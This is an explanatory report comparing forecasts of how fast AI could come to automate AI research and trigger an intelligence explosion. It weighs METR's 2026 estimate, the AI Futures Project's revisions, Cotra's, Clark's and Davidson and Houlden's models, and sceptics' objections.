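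Better data could settle some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It includes a first set of Anthropic's own figures, and the company plans to give independent evaluators continuing access. Regular data on compute allocation would make it possible to test Tadepalli's objection directly, by showing whether research compute began to grow faster when the models began to improve faster.

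## What the loops imply for takeoff forecasts

On 5 November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On 10 November, a group of forecasters concluded that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. On 22 November, a commentator who had at first endorsed METR's findings argued that people were changing their minds too quickly. They had all read the same assessment but disagreed about how much of the faster pace came from AI and how far it would go.

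Forecasts can also seem to disagree more than they do because they predict different events, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*. AI might take over AI research and still be of little use in a hospital. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore separates two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

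### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027. That was never quite the group's central forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, though 2027 was still his single most likely year.

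In the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff to superintelligence lasts about a year. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, writes that the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster, and compounding such boosts gave the one-year takeoff. The forecast therefore relies on researchers' guesses about how much a lack of extra compute would limit progress.

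The dates have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model. By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

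The December and November revisions both depended largely on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. In December the group lowered its estimate. In November it calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the probability of a factor that high had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

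A surprise this large can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. If METR's evidence was five times as likely with a true factor of at least 1.7 as with a lower one, a forecaster who had given a factor that high a 4% chance should raise it to about 17%. Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the model runs that matched 1.7, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. They think the model needs changing, which is a reason to distrust the 4%, but the February date comes from the same model.

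The simpler extrapolations are more persuasive because some don't depend on any further acceleration. If research taste keeps improving at the recent pace, it reaches the required level in July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can do point to late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on recent data from one company, so an error in those data could shift several of them together.

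The extrapolations also assume that research taste improves along with the capabilities METR could measure. In the model runs that match METR's estimate, AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The agents that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 appeared to have considerably worse taste, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be better.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

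### Davidson and Houlden on speed and size

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would speed up once AI has fully automated AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, including about a 20% chance of more than ten years in one. The remaining 40% or so covers a smaller speedup or none.

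Tripling the pace of AI progress would require software to improve more than three times as fast, because a "year of progress" includes the usual growth in computing power, while the forecast includes only gains from software. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates of threefold a year for algorithms and four- to fivefold for training compute. At those rates, software would have to improve about seven times as fast as before to deliver three years of total progress in one. Any growth in computing power during the explosion would add to that progress.

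Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold software gain might mean. A company that started with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would end up with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their own model extremely basic and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

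### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra estimates from METR's doubling that algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to those improvements, and compute has stayed on trend, effective labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold.

Her rough figure for today is even higher, about tenfold, because faster progress ups the rate at which easy improvements run out. For example, if research effort had to triple every year to sustain the old pace, it has to grow ninefold a year to sustain double that pace. If the supply of people and chips keeps growing as before, AI has to contribute a further threefold increase every year.

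This reasoning supports both a fast forecast and a slow one. If the boost from AI keeps growing, superintelligence arrives within a year on Cotra's naive extrapolation. But if the boost stops growing, the doubled pace fades.

The extrapolation depends most on the assumption about experimental compute. If Anthropic's experimental compute was twice its trend level, Greenblatt's formula from the previous section implies that doubling the pace required only about three times the effective labour, rather than more than five times.

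Cotra has reason to worry that her forecasts underestimate the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, her median forecast was that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, was already about 12 hours. By March, her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative", as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

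### Clark's forecast of a self-built successor

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he bases the forecast mainly on public evidence. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes a system that someone could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and leave to do the rest.

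His case rests on how quickly agents have improved at the separate parts of AI engineering. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench tests how well agents can turn a small pretrained model into a useful one. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams made.

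These tasks all have checkable results, which Clark acknowledges makes some of them, such as writing kernels, unusually easy to automate. He also doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas. But, like Anthropic, he thinks most progress comes from routine engineering, so an uncreative AI could still advance the field, though more slowly.

Clark's forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, since an AI that builds a slightly better successor every six months, the pace people manage today, would satisfy it. The forecast is unusually easy to test because it comes with dates. ForkLog reports that Clark gives a 30% chance for 2027, and that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a deficiency that only human invention can fix.

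### The 2025 survey

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

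The question required effective compute to grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which is a factor of 3 million to 11 million at the growth rates above. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, software would have to improve five to six times as fast as before. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take more than 20 times as much effective research labour if research compute also stayed on trend.

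A doubled pace at one company is therefore well short of what the survey asked about. The last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027. If a developer started that period at twice its old pace and sped up steadily, it would have to reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average triple the old pace.

The forecasters also said how various test results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, to 20.5%. Superhuman scores on day-long tasks, which many forecasters already expected by 2027, would change neither group's forecasts much. The groups are very small, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are fragile.

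### Why others expect slower progress

Lambert argued in March 2026 that self-improvement is real but "lossy". Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Each extra agent also helps less. Lambert thinks a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could come up with 300 tasks a day for agents to do. People will also continue to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

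The limit on supervision would matter less if agents could divide up the work themselves. But copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, as Anthropic's research agents did when nobody gave them different directions.

Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though he thinks AI could still become a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. Whether progress looks linear depends on the measure, since a steady rise on Epoch's capabilities index has coincided with exponential growth in models' time horizons.

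In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that AI faces a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. One piece of evidence for such a brake is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, though patents are a crude measure of discovery. Rising difficulty also doesn't settle whether progress will slow, because AI might increase research effort even faster, which 19th-century inventors' ideas could not do.

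Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies most directly to the November forecasts. He doubts that AI is multiplying labour as much as they imply. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, that speedup would be worth as much as 11 times the experimental compute under Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to giving up its models.

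OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep using frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to working only 1.3 times as fast. However, this estimate leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, which was already fairly capable. The survey also covered OpenAI, whereas METR studied Anthropic. The answers are a good reason to distrust reports of tenfold gains, but they don't rule out a large total effect.

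Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal models were now decisive, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind.

Other sceptics each focus on one scarce input. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments is right, it would rule out a software-only explosion, and Tom Reed expects data shortages to add several years to a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that agents working alone may quickly run out of easy improvements.

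The table shows which loop each view depends on and what would count most against it.

| Forecast | Prediction | Main loop | Feedback it takes for granted | Most damaging finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Agent-run research | Index scores and staff reports reflect research ability | Research taste lags far behind benchmark scores |
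| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 60% chance of over three years' progress in one, after full automation | All software loops | Experiments on existing chips keep showing what works | Returns to research fall below the threshold without more chips |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if acceleration compounds | Agent-run research | METR's measurements of progress and its causes | Research compute grew far above trend |
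| Clark, May 2026 | 60% chance of a self-built successor by the end of 2028 | Agent-run research and code search | Checkable tasks represent the rest of AI research | Agents still can't direct open-ended projects |
| METR survey, August 2025 | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) for a tripled pace before 2029 | Software, especially post-training | Experts can compare very different models | A pace well above double throughout 2027 |
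| Lambert, March 2026 | Roughly linear progress, no fast takeoff | Agent-run research, with losses | People must keep judging the results | Thousands of agents make major discoveries without supervision |
| Allen, 2011 | Progress slows as knowledge grows (no date) | Ideas that lead to further ideas | Patents reflect the rate of discovery | AI raises research effort faster than difficulty grows |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2027 unlikely | Agent-run research, with little spillover | Researchers know what AI is worth to them | AI built for research masters other fields from little data |

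### Narrow and broad acceleration

In most fast forecasts, AI first excels at AI research and then at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues model this step separately, distinguishing narrow capability, $C_1$, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, $C_2$, which matters to the wider economy. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into research, so it can accelerate without broad capability accelerating too.

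For broad capability to accelerate too, the effect of better algorithms on it must not weaken too quickly. If $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, the condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A}+\frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A}>1$$

The first two terms are the strength of the research loop, as before. The last term measures how the effect of algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if that effect weakens.

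If a research loop has a strength of 1.2 and a last term of −0.3, the total is 0.9, so broad capability doesn't accelerate. After ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability is growing only half as fast. People inside the AI company would see explosive progress in algorithms, while people at a hospital would see progress slow down.

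A narrow acceleration would probably cover every field where checking an answer takes little time or money. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress in software, mathematics and games, and perhaps in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier work. Breakthroughs in mathematics are therefore weak evidence of a broad takeoff, because a narrow acceleration would produce them too.

The dispute over spillover also came up at CSET's workshop, where some participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Such an AI would need broad skills, since it would have to design experiments, process data, manage computing resources and come up with new ideas. It could also produce its own training material. One employee of a frontier company had used AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments.

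Other participants thought AI would need costly data and adaptation in each new field. In many fields, researchers also have to see one result before they can design the next test. Lambert adds that models have tended to level off around human taste on tasks such as writing, because people disagree about what is better.

Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task. If automated researchers greatly improve it, a narrow acceleration could quickly become broad, though fields with slow experiments would still lag behind. The latest models get better over repeated board games, which is modest evidence that sample efficiency is improving.

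The survey's respondents disagreed in the same way. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. METR reports that the superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers, as well as human intervention, to hinder such events.

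### Why the same evidence fits opposed forecasts

CSET's workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. Bottlenecks don't last.
- Fizzle: AI takes over just as much of the work, but the discoveries are too small to keep the process going.
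- Amdahl's law, named after a rule about computer speed: AI automates some tasks completely, and the tasks it can't do set the pace.
- Expanding pie: progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

In all four, agents first take over coding and researchers get more done, so the early data look much the same. Each side can also explain away results that don't fit its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit to the models' intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see a sign that it will continue, while those who expect slow progress suspect that the tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

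METR estimates that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled. Lifland and colleagues treat this as the start of a takeoff. Tadepalli notes that the estimate gives no reason to revise a forecast that progress will stall between AI research and general superintelligence, because METR didn't study that step.

More months of data will separate the views only slowly. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace. If the pace stays there, the next six months will bring one year's worth of old progress. If the pace doubles every year, they will bring 1.2 years' worth, and if half of the extra speed disappears every year, they will bring 0.9. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which ran from 1.3 to 3. After three years, the totals in the same three cases are 6, 20 and 4.3 years' worth.

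CSET suggests tracking how AI companies work as well as how their models score. It ranks research tasks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next gives some warning before it can set strategy, though few tests exist for the higher levels.

### Four scenarios and their early signs

If small experiments and automatic tests are enough to guide research, agents can use them to find improvements that carry over to full-size models. Progress then speeds up from one generation to the next until it levels off, either because software nears its limits or, as Ord argued, because rounds of improvement can't get any shorter. Companies would see the earliest signs internally, as the methods agents discover kept their advantage at full scale and new ones arrived faster while research compute stayed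 on trend. Outsiders might first notice a widening gap between released models and the ones companies use internally, but that could also happen because companies hold back models for safety or commercial reasons.

If experimental compute is the bottleneck, progress speeds up and then slows again. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, unlimited labour can raise research effort at most fivefold. If the return to research effort is one, software then ends up five times better than it would otherwise have been, a lead of about a year and a half at threefold growth a year. After that, software improves only as fast as the growth in chips allows, which is about the old pace if research compute triples every year. The first sign would be that companies stop giving agents a larger share of their research chips, even as the agents improve, because the chips are worth more for experiments. The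 share could also stop rising because agents take less compute to run, so the number of agents matters too.

A shortage of judgement and a shortage of data would produce different signs. If judgement is scarce, research levels off at a pace set by how many projects people can direct and check. Companies would keep hiring senior scientists while needing fewer engineers, and researchers would keep finding new work that agents couldn't do. If data outside AI research are scarce, the research loop can keep accelerating, but its benefits stay uneven, with scores in coding and mathematics improving faster than performance in fields where feedback is slow or disputed. The earliest sign of a data shortage would be that each new model still needs about as many examples as the last to learn an unfamiliar job.

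Chip and economic loops could still accelerate AI progress if software progress fades. Forethought argues that explosions involving chip technology and the whole supply chain remain possible without a software explosion. They would start more gradually but could later become very fast. For several years, progress might look like an ordinary investment boom with slowing software gains, then speed up as new factories and better chips came into use.

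Orders for chipmaking machines would rise years before the extra chips arrived, but hopeful investors can fund those orders too. A stronger sign would be AI companies paying for a growing share of their chips out of revenue, since their spending still depends largely on outside investment. If factories took less time to build, or produced more with the same equipment, that would show that AI was also helping with production.
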